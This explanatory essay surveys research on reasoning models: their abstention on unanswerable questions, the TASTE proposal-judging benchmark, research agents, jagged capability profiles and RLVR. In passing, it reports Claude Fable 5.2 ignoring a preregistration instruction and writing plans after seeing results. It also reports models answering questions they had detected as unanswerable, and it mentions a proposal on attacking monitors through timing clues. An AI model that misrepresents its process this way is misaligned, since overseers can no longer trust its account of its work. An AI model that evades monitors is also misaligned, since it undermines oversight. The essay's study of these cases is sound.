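Longer thinking did not solve the problem. When the researchers raised s1.1's thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for o1 were mixed. The models' chains of thought often contained doubts that did not appear in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally detect that a problem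 is unsolvable but answer it anyway. Since the models can often detect that a question is unanswerable, a lack of reasoning ability can't be the whole explanation for their failure to abstain.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared six pairs of reasoning and ordinary chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They warned the reasoning models in the prompt that information might be missing, but all of these models were still worse at abstaining than at answering. The chat models were better at abstaining overall. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of the chain of thought, but kept reasoning. In a related experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

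Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the models' problem to reasoning training, but the pairs of models they compared don't completely isolate its effect. In one pair, DeepSeek trained the reasoning model and Meta trained the chat model, so the two also differed in their other training.

Developers can reward abstention directly. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained several small reasoning models with a reward that discouraged further thinking once a model had worked out whether information was missing. Abstention performance improved by an average of 14.7 per cent, and chains of thought became 44 per cent shorter. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for declining unanswerable questions and identifying what was missing. On such questions, the model performed about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1.

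These results favour the view that the reward determines what improves. They give less reason to expect better real advice, because researchers could label the training questions as unanswerable in advance, often after removing a fact themselves. A patient's question comes with no such label, and an adviser should sometimes answer even when a minor detail is missing. None of these studies tested the largest models of 2026.

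### Judging research proposals

Nobody can write an answer key for which research project deserves the next four months of work, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models agree with experienced researchers. The benchmark, created through Anthropic's fellowship programme, has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model has to predict which proposal in each pair a researcher scored higher.

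Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to 45 questions, most of them derived from human-written proposals. One proposal was to test whether a model can attack a monitoring system more successfully if it can observe clues such as response delays. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question.

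At first the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Baig and colleagues then had them report their confidence, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. After that, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The table shows how often the researchers agreed, in per cent.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
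|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| Any | 53 | 49 |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, by 9 points, which is about one standard error with 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after. Averaging two partners' original scores gave 57 per cent, so discussion may have added something, but the evidence is weak.

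Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose two proposals a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Agreement on these pairs was 83 per cent when both proposals answered the same question and 79 per cent when they answered different ones. Finally, they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which cut the set from 166 pairs to 92, drawn from 50 proposals.

Other researchers agreed with the final labels an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Often no single person outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues had to compare scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83 per cent agreement.

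The 77 per cent figure comes from relatively easy cases, in which at least one researcher was confident and saw a large difference. Two researchers also supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark reflects their preferences more than the field's. Recordings of the discussions show that about 17 per cent of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about matters that experiments could help settle, such as how well a technique would work, and 21 per cent came from differences over how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count, which experiments can't resolve.

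None of the 19 models matched the researchers. Claude Fable 5 did best with 60 per cent, followed by Kimi K3 with 59. Claude Opus 5 scored 51, GPT-5.6 Sol 48 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest, 41. Fable 5 rose from 48 per cent with low reasoning effort to 60 with maximum effort, and from 46 to 58 when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with more reasoning effort in both formats.

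### How much can 92 pairs show?

If the pairs were independent, the standard error of Fable 5's score would be:

- √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 0.051, or 5.1 points

The 95 per cent interval runs from 50 to 70, so its lower end is at chance. But it is calculated as if the pairs were independent, and some pairs share a proposal. A model that misjudges one proposal may get up to ten pairs wrong. Fifty proposals can form only 25 pairs with no overlap, and a test of that size would have a standard error of 9.8 points. The true standard error probably lies between 9.8 points and the smaller value used for the interval.

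Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and the best of 19 independent random guessers would score about 60 per cent on average over 92 pairs. Random guessers would average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, while the 19 models average 51.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.1. The models judged the same pairs, so their scores are not fully independent, but the ranking alone gives little reason to think any of them has research taste.

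With extra thinking, Fable 5 got about 11 more pairs correct. How surprising this is depends on how many of its answers changed. If 30 changed, a net gain of 11 is 2.0 standard errors, but if 50 changed, it is 1.6. The gain in the other scoring format is weak confirmation because that test used the same proposals and labels.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is sensitive to four proposals that appear ten times each. Without them, Fable 5 scored 62 per cent on the remaining 52 pairs and the researchers about 70 per cent.

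### How the models went wrong

Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but only 31 per cent on the 18 pairs that answered the same one. Its explanations for those 18 often based the choice on how well a proposal answered the question, although it had been instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on these pairs, or about three more correct out of 18. Training a model to answer whatever question it receives could produce this bias, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

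The same five models also judged which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. Their importance ratings correlated strongly with their overall choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings predicted the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51) but had little influence on the models' own choices. The models could often identify the more novel proposal but gave novelty too little weight by these researchers' standards.

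In an informal trial in December 2025, the team chose two of 40 proposals that a model had generated and entered them in a real selection round without revealing their origin. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Judging a proposal takes minutes, but carrying out a research project requires a long series of decisions about what to try next. Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent (a model that can run programs and browse the web) on the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model for tables. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with its reasoning set to extra high, and for each question it had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing credits. The original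 authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

The agents completed the engineering and needed human help only with one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired rented computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the table paper 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to the ones they had started with themselves. The agents then tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, gave up the ambitious ones and wrote papers about negative results. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

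The two agents backtracked on small points, rerunning experiments and correcting errors. Neither abandoned its overall approach and started again, even though both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. This is some evidence against the general-skill view, which holds that habits such as backtracking should carry over from mathematics. Judging when to abandon a research project may be a different skill from judging when to abandon a calculation.

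The agents found it easier to recognise a weak paper than to decide what to do about it. Their own model reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Reasoning seems to have helped with some parts of the work. Two trial runs without reasoning produced poorer literature reviews and much worse writing, but showed the same basic failures. Kirgis and colleagues judged the resulting papers themselves and thought them too weak to send to the original authors, so there are no comparable scores. Another run on the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, used a real-world dataset but repeated most of the failures.

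Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had already answered the questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Each agent had to submit a paper, which may have pushed it toward a negative result when it had nothing better.

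People also had trouble predicting the outcome. Before the runs, 12 of the project's collaborators gave a median probability of 30 per cent that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which did not happen.

### Does reasoning help less when people do the checking?

The evidence doesn't show that reasoning helps steadily less as grading relies more on human judgment. When researchers removed a fact needed to answer a question, the correct response was clearly to say that it couldn't be answered, but reasoning training made models worse at doing so. On TASTE, which depends entirely on human opinion, extra thinking may have raised one model's score by 12 points. What the training rewarded explains these results better than who grades the answers.

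Human checks also make any benefit look smaller than it is. Suppose each pair of proposals has a right answer, and each researcher finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability a = q² + (1 − q)². If a model's errors are also independent of theirs, its measured gain in accuracy is its true gain multiplied by:

- 2q − 1 = √(2a − 1)

If raters agree 77 per cent of the time, as on TASTE, a true gain of 10 points would appear as about 7. With the 53 per cent agreement that Baig and colleagues found before discussion and filtering, it would appear as 2.4 points. The students who read short stories agreed 51.9 per cent of the time, which would reduce it to 2, although taste in fiction may have no right answer. A study that compares how much reasoning helps across such tasks needs to correct for rater disagreement before concluding that reasoning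 helps less with one task than another.

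## Why the same model is strong at some tasks and weak at others

TASTE showed that models that solve competition mathematics can still score close to chance when choosing between research proposals. Researchers call this pattern a jagged profile, meaning that a model does much better than people on some tasks and worse than them on others that look no harder.

The name comes from Karpathy's *Jagged Intelligence*, a social media post of July 2024. It described models that could solve complex mathematics problems but said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, miscounted the letter r in "barrier" and made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe. People's abilities, he argued, are "highly correlated" and grow together from birth to adulthood. He did not think the failures were fundamental, and he mainly blamed models' poor knowledge of their own limits, which he expected better training to improve. O'Toole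 (2026), in *Phrase*, a note on the term's history, reports that Ethan Mollick replied within three minutes, pointing to a 2023 paper he had co-written about a "jagged technological frontier". Karpathy answered that he might have come across it.

People are uneven too, so a measure of jaggedness needs a human baseline. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring a model's distance from the human average on each task, in human standard deviations, and then the spread of those distances:

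- z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation
- jaggedness index = standard deviation of z across tasks

An index of zero means that the model is the same distance above or below the human average on every task. In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro is 2.29 above the average on the competition and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, so its index is lower, at 0.91.

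Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tasks are too few to describe a profile. The baselines also differ, since the mathematics score is relative to expert humans. The index can also fall because scores approach the maximum on the tests. A model with perfect marks on both would score 0.47, regardless of how much better it had become at one task than the other.

There are three common explanations for why a model is strong at some tasks and weak at others. Models may be strong at tasks where a program can check their answers, or at tasks developers have put more effort and data into. Or a single general ability may raise their scores on all tasks, and the differences between tasks may be small compared with its effect.

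### Clocks and car washes

Checkable answers are not enough to make a model good at a task. Reading an analog clock meets all of Karpathy's conditions for practice, since a clock shows one time and a program could draw millions of clock faces with known answers. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the best model on ClockBench, a test of clock reading, got 50.1 per cent right, while a Gemini model earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Halfbuilt (2026) identifies the best ClockBench model as GPT-5.4. People got 90.1 per cent on the test, according to R&D World.

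That score was already a large improvement on the top score of 13.3 per cent that The Decoder reported when ClockBench appeared in 2025. The Decoder also reported that the best model's median error was an hour, compared with three minutes for people.

Reasoning models scored lower than their non-reasoning counterparts in the ranking on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, which is older than the AI Index figure. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 32.8 per cent, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4 in its ordinary version and 14.4 in its thinking version. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so the ranking can't show that reasoning caused the lower scores. But it provides no evidence that reasoning training transfers to reading clocks, perhaps because a long chain of thought can't correct an angle the model misread at the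 start.

The other well-known counterexample is a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a Mastodon user who tried four chatbots, all of which said to walk. In February 2026, Wunderlich put it to 53 models through Opper, a company that provides access to many models (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). On the first try, 42 said to walk. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time, including the small and older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and 33 were never right, including GPT-5.2. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 per cent said to drive.

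Reasoning helped some models here but not all. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. Perplexity's Sonar Pro was right four times, but its reasoning version never was.

By June 2026 the results were a little better. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* polled 35 models once each, and 12 correctly said to drive while 22 said to walk. That is 34 per cent correct, compared with 21 per cent on the first try in February, but the lists of models differ and chance could produce a gap this large. Single answers are also unreliable. GPT-5.5 said to drive in this poll but to walk in another Opper poll that month, in which Claude Opus 4.8 said to drive. In a third Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.7 said to walk if the car wash was 50 metres away but to drive if it was 100 metres away. Sonar Pro, which searches the web, had found pages describing the "car wash test" by name,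 so its correct answer is weak evidence of common sense.

Yubo Li and colleagues studied the cause in *The Model Says Walk* (2026). They measured how strongly seven open models leaned toward each answer:

- s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of +2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive". Six of the seven models favoured walking on all six phrasings of the question, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. The team then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with a question about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. Driving is the right answer to the car-wash question at any distance, because the car has to be there. But the need to bring the car only lowered each model's score by a roughly constant amount, so a short distance could still outweigh it.

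When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the task in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), it probably had the knowledge it needed. The model was right in all 100 attempts when its instructions consisted only of a structured reasoning method called STAR. When the same method was part of a longer set of instructions, the model was right in 0 or 6 of 20 attempts, depending on the version.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether the failure extends beyond one famous question. They wrote 1,145 requests that invite calculation but rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, avoided the mistake on 54.8 per cent of the requests, and eight models did so on fewer than 30 per cent. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along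 with the request anyway in 44 per cent of cases. Models that had gone along with a request could often state the underlying fact when asked about it without the misleading task. The researchers kept requests that a strong model had got wrong during development, so the scores do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

Supporters of Karpathy's argument have a good reply to both cases. He claimed that models can practise checkable tasks, but developers may not have trained them to read clocks. The car-wash question has an easily checked answer, but training would require thousands of different questions with hidden requirements, and a program can't generate those as easily as it can draw clocks. This reply saves the argument by narrowing it to the claim that checkable answers make fast improvement possible, while developers' training choices determine where it happens.

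### What developers choose to train

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a small example of how training data can make a model strong at some tasks and weak at others. Bhatia trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The solutions started from random boards. The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, but it failed on a board one move from the solution and kept moving tiles on a board that was already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

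Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million random boards has roughly a 72 per cent chance of containing none. These easy boards, which a child would learn first, were the most unfamiliar to this model.

Bhatia's model is an extreme case because it was trained only by imitation and only on the puzzle. Developers of large models can also add the missing examples once they know about a failure. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* calls this "whack-a-mole", because developers fix failing prompts one at a time and a small change of wording can bring the failure back.

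Anonymous notes on Karpathy's views, also titled *Jagged Intelligence*, give another example. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, and Karpathy reportedly attributed most of the gain to chess games that someone at OpenAI had added to the training data, rather than to the model's greater size.

If developers' choices matter, models of similar overall strength should have different weak spots. On ClockBench, Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4 per cent and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 32.8, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 8.3. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) found similar differences in November 2026 on difficult professional tasks in 11 fields. Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, GPT-6 Astra in materials science and AI research, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and, narrowly, software engineering. Models from the same family sometimes had very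 similar strengths, as one would expect if they shared training data.

Some of these differences don't reflect ability. Kan and colleagues note that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and probably gave Gemini its lead in biology. In finance and law, nearly every model scored exactly zero, so those tests are too hard to compare models. The zeros also don't show that models are worse at law than at chip design, because the tasks may differ in difficulty.

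An even larger gap appeared in Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler's *DrivingBench*, in which models steer a real Toyota through a course of cones. GPT-6 Astra covered 49 per cent of the course on its first attempt and finished on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 covered 9, 10 and 45 per cent in its three attempts. With so few runs, the results might be different if the test were repeated.

This explanation is hard to test because developers rarely publish where they spend their effort. If a model does well at chess, an observer can always suppose that someone added chess data, so no result could count against the explanation. Altman did say where the effort went when he explained GPT-5.2's weak writing, but such disclosures are rare.

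### Do scores rise together?

Anthropic has reported one result that effort alone would not explain. In its launch material for Claude Fable 5.2, which Zvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the company claims that the model became much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it had "never explicitly been trained" to do. This is the developer's own account, and the model may have trained on something similar. But one would expect this kind of improvement if a general ability lies behind most of what models do. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, however, told The Indian Express in April 2026 that AI has "a lot of different skills" rather than general intelligence.

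Researchers can look for a general ability by giving many models the same tests and checking whether the models that do well on one also do well on the others. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number, is most informative if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest.

The scores that Wu and colleagues published allow a small calculation of this kind. For six of the 12 models, the table gives the percentage of each type of trap that the model avoided.

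| Model | Missing prerequisite | Wrong environment | Impossible timing or biology | Broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3 | 45.7 | 62.5 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.1 | 25.6 | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 27.6 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.2 | 10.4 | 19.3 | 14.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 11.1 |

Across the 12 models, the correlations between columns range from 0.76 to 0.98, and one common factor accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation. Even so, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 22 points on missing prerequisites and trails it by 17 on broken rules. Progress over time doesn't fully explain the common factor, since the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than DeepSeek-R1 on all four types.

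These are four versions of one test, so a strong common factor is not surprising. Its size also depends on which models the researcher includes. Suppose every test score is the sum of a general ability and a strength specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then:

- r = G² / (G² + S²)

Here G is the standard deviation of general ability across the models, and S is that of the specific strengths. If G is 10 points and S is 5, the correlation is 0.8. Among only the leading models, G might fall to 3, which would lower the correlation to 0.26 with S unchanged. Among the four best models that Wu and colleagues tested, the correlation between missing prerequisites and broken rules is −0.55. Four models are too few for a reliable estimate, but a user choosing between leading models may mostly see differences in specific strengths, even if general ability explains most of the variation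 across a wider range of models.

Models' scores on different tasks can be highly correlated and still form a jagged profile. If every model scored 60 points higher in mathematics than in clock reading, the two scores could correlate perfectly while every model remained far above people in mathematics and far below them in clock reading. Karpathy's contrast with human abilities conflates the correlation between scores with the profile they form. Models' scores may rise together, as people's do, and still form a very different profile from people's.

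The choice of benchmarks also biases the answer. Most benchmarks need an answer key, and developers can train on problems with answer keys, so similar training can raise many scores at once. A factor calculated from such tests may partly measure how much of this training a model has had. It cannot show whether advice or taste also improves, because the tests don't cover them. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni makes a similar objection to human intelligence testing in Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*. He argues that psychologists keep finding one general factor because every test uses questions with verifiable solutions, which excludes questions like "How do I live a good life?" He also claims that the ability to solve problems with verifiable solutions is unrelated to the ability to answer questions without them, but his essay offers no measurements to support this.

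Adding tests that people grade would help, but disagreement between graders lowers correlations, just as it shrinks measured gains:

- observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation between math and taste were 0.8, and the tests had reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.43. A researcher could easily mistake the low correlation for evidence that taste is a separate ability. Including human-graded tests without correcting for their low reliability can therefore make the common factor look too weak, although leaving them out can make it look too strong.

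### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and described his trials in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in November 2026. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He says the model is "almost" AGI and calls it "Jagged AGI". He writes that its jaggedness no longer consists of simple errors or invented facts.

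Mollick asked Fable for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take him no more than 20 minutes a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students. Fable estimated a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success, but Mollick stopped before launch because he worried that the business would charge people for a poor product.

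Mollick also asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it engaging. The first version was a website for a fifteen-week course with tests, accurate but joyless. After Mollick complained, Fable made a children's game that involved ringing bells, and he had to object again. It also wrote confident interpretations of poems without accounting for what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem in minutes but identified none of them on its own. Mollick thought the finished site would have taken people months.

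The research paper had a clever design. Fable estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17 per cent when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity did not show similar changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. Mollick judged the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism from its reviewing agents with a new analysis and never cut anything. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents similarly responded to criticism by adding caveats. Rewarding a model for each point it covers, as the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied do, would encourage this habit, but we can't tell from Mollick's trial what caused it.

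One of the paper's faults was a much simpler failure to follow instructions. Mollick had asked Fable to preregister its methods, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results. Fable instead kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results. Anyone could have checked whether it followed this instruction, so Mollick's own trial gives some reason to doubt that taste is the only remaining weakness.

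Trials like these can show what a model can do at least once, and an experienced judge may notice faults that benchmarks don't measure. But they can't show how often a model succeeds. Mollick described six projects, including a video, games for a small keyboard and a study of 1,186 stories. A model that fails 39 per cent of the time would still complete six projects in a row without serious errors about one time in twenty, and no human had fully checked the research paper for errors. Mollick also chose the tasks, knew that an AI had done the work and compared it with his memory of students' work. In a blind comparison, several professors would grade a mix of Fable's plans and real students' plans without knowing which were which.

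Repeating the tasks independently is expensive. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) found Mollick's account convincing but couldn't afford to run the model long enough to try the tasks himself.

### Has the unevenness narrowed since 2024?

The gap has narrowed on the simple tasks that made jaggedness famous. The best clock-reading score rose from 13 to 50 per cent between the launch of ClockBench and the 2026 AI Index, and by 2026 even a critic like Mastroianni accepted that models had learned to count the letters in "strawberry". These gains are weak evidence that models have become more even overall, because developers can fix well-known failures without fixing others.

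Wu and colleagues were still finding many simple errors in July 2026, although they had to search for questions that would expose them. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models have since succeeded both and may do better.

Models can also be strong at answering questions in a subject but weak at longer work in it. R&D World, citing the AI Index, reports that the best model scored 93 per cent on GPQA's science questions, compared with 81.2 per cent for human experts. On PaperArena, a test of research work, the best system scored 38.8 per cent, while experts with doctorates scored 83.5 per cent.

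Mollick's view that the weakness has moved to taste and selection fits his results, but that weakness may not be new. Readers complained about predictable stories and formulaic prose long before Fable 5.2. Poor selection matters more now because models produce enough good material that someone has to choose among it. A model from 2024 could not have written a 182-page study with a clever research design, so its users had little reason to complain that it never cut anything.

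## Does human judgment cap what models can learn without a verifier?

Mollick had to tell Claude Fable 5.2 that its literature course was joyless before it made the course more engaging. If models need people to point out such faults, human judgment may limit how good their work can become. The argument for this human-data ceiling has four premises:

1. Imitation brings a model to roughly the level of the people it imitates.
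2. Reinforcement learning can take a model further only if the reward does not depend on human ability.
3. Open-ended tasks have no such reward.
4. Skills learned on checkable problems do not transfer well enough to fill the gap.

If all four claims are true, models will keep improving at mathematics and code but stay near human level at writing, strategy and advice. Different people defend different parts of the argument. Guo and colleagues believe imitation has a cap that a verifier removes. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which proposes learning from demonstrations instead, describes RLVR as "fundamentally constrained to verifiable tasks". Ord suggests that performance on unverified tasks may plateau at a lower level, which is a version of the claim about transfer.

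### How far imitation can go

A model that imitates many people can do better than most of them. If three doctors each make the right diagnosis 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 89.6 per cent of the time. A model that has learned from thousands of doctors and gives the most common diagnosis benefits in the same way. But if medical schools taught all of them the same false rule, the model will repeat it, because choosing the most common answer can't cancel out a mistake they all share.

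Imitation therefore limits what a model can learn, but the limit is above the typical person's level. To go beyond what a profession collectively knows, a model needs another source of information, which a verifier is supposed to provide.

### Does RLVR add ability or bring it out?

The Tsinghua study that Patel raised with Douglas casts doubt on how much a verifier adds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem:

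- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model might solve each of two problems 5 per cent of the time and, after RLVR, solve one of them 90 per cent of the time and the other never. Its average pass@1 would rise from 5 to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 would fall from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its RLVR version when each had 128 attempts. A base model could also solve nearly all the competition problems that its RLVR version could. The team concluded that RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably without giving it new ways to reason. By contrast, a model distilled from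 DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts they had, so imitating a stronger teacher extended what it could do.

#### Lucky answers

A base model given hundreds of attempts may reach some right answers through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model answered 25 of them correctly, and for 24 it wrote at least one valid chain of thought. The RLVR model did so for 23 out of 25.

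Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They used a stricter measure, which counts a problem as solved only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. On this measure, the RLVR model DAPO-Qwen-32B beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. However, a small language model graded the chains of thought, and it may have rejected some of the base model's valid solutions because they were untidy.

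They also explain how a reward that ignores the chain of thought can still improve it. With a large group of attempts at one problem, the average advantage of a correct chain under GRPO is:

- (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

Here c is the share of chains that are correct, α is the chance that a correct chain leads to the right answer, β is the same chance for a faulty chain, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If c is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, correct chains get an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty chains get −0.36. Training favours correct chains as long as α is greater than β.

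This result also suggests why the method may work poorly for advice or strategy. If the reward is the approval of readers who often miss faulty reasoning, α and β may be nearly equal. Training would then do little to favour sound reasoning.

#### Training on problems the model has already solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what it means. Most RLVR updates concern problems the model has solved at least once in eight attempts. A model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is already practically certain to solve it in 256 attempts, so more practice on it cannot raise pass@256, but can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1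 on two difficult tests only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

They then restricted updates to problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, but a method that penalises wrong answers can still make the failed attempts less likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests. Even under ordinary RLVR, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the apparently new problems, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts would fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

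The effect also depends on the model and the task. Cheng and colleagues found that on mathematics competition problems, their 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its base model when both were allowed enough attempts, but their 32-billion-parameter model never did. On logic-grid puzzles, which Qwen had probably seen less often in pre-training, both sizes learned to solve problems that their base models could not.

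Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026). They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, some of them rare, then used reinforcement learning to train it further on the rare ones. Pass@k rose at first but later fell as the classifier forgot the common digits. They argue that language models behave similarly. Training on hard problems extends what a model can do, but training on them for long makes it worse at easy ones. The gains show in an unfamiliar subject, where the model has little to forget, but forgetting can hide them in mathematics, which the base model already knows well.

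#### A few decisions

A newer experiment shows that changing a small share of a base model's tokens can recover most of the gain from RLVR. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) started with a small base model that solved 10.0 per cent of 120 competition problems on a single attempt. RLVR raised this to 19.3 per cent. The researchers then had the base model write again, but substituted the RLVR model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4 per cent of the time. This scored 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain.

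Making the base model start with "Alright", as the RLVR model usually did, recovered 35 per cent of the gain by itself. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, while the RLVR model solved 61.4 per cent.

This looks like strong evidence that the base model already had the ability, but it could not choose those few tokens on its own. Making it favour its most probable solutions brought no consistent gain on these problems. An early choice can also change the rest of an answer, and the combined model's answers were almost twice as long as the base model's.

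The difference between adding an ability and bringing out one the model already has may not be very deep. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR strengthens simple skills, which the model can then combine into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a base model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time. It can do every step, but the full solution is out of reach in practice because it will succeed only about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the whole problem 12 per cent of the time.

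#### What either answer implies

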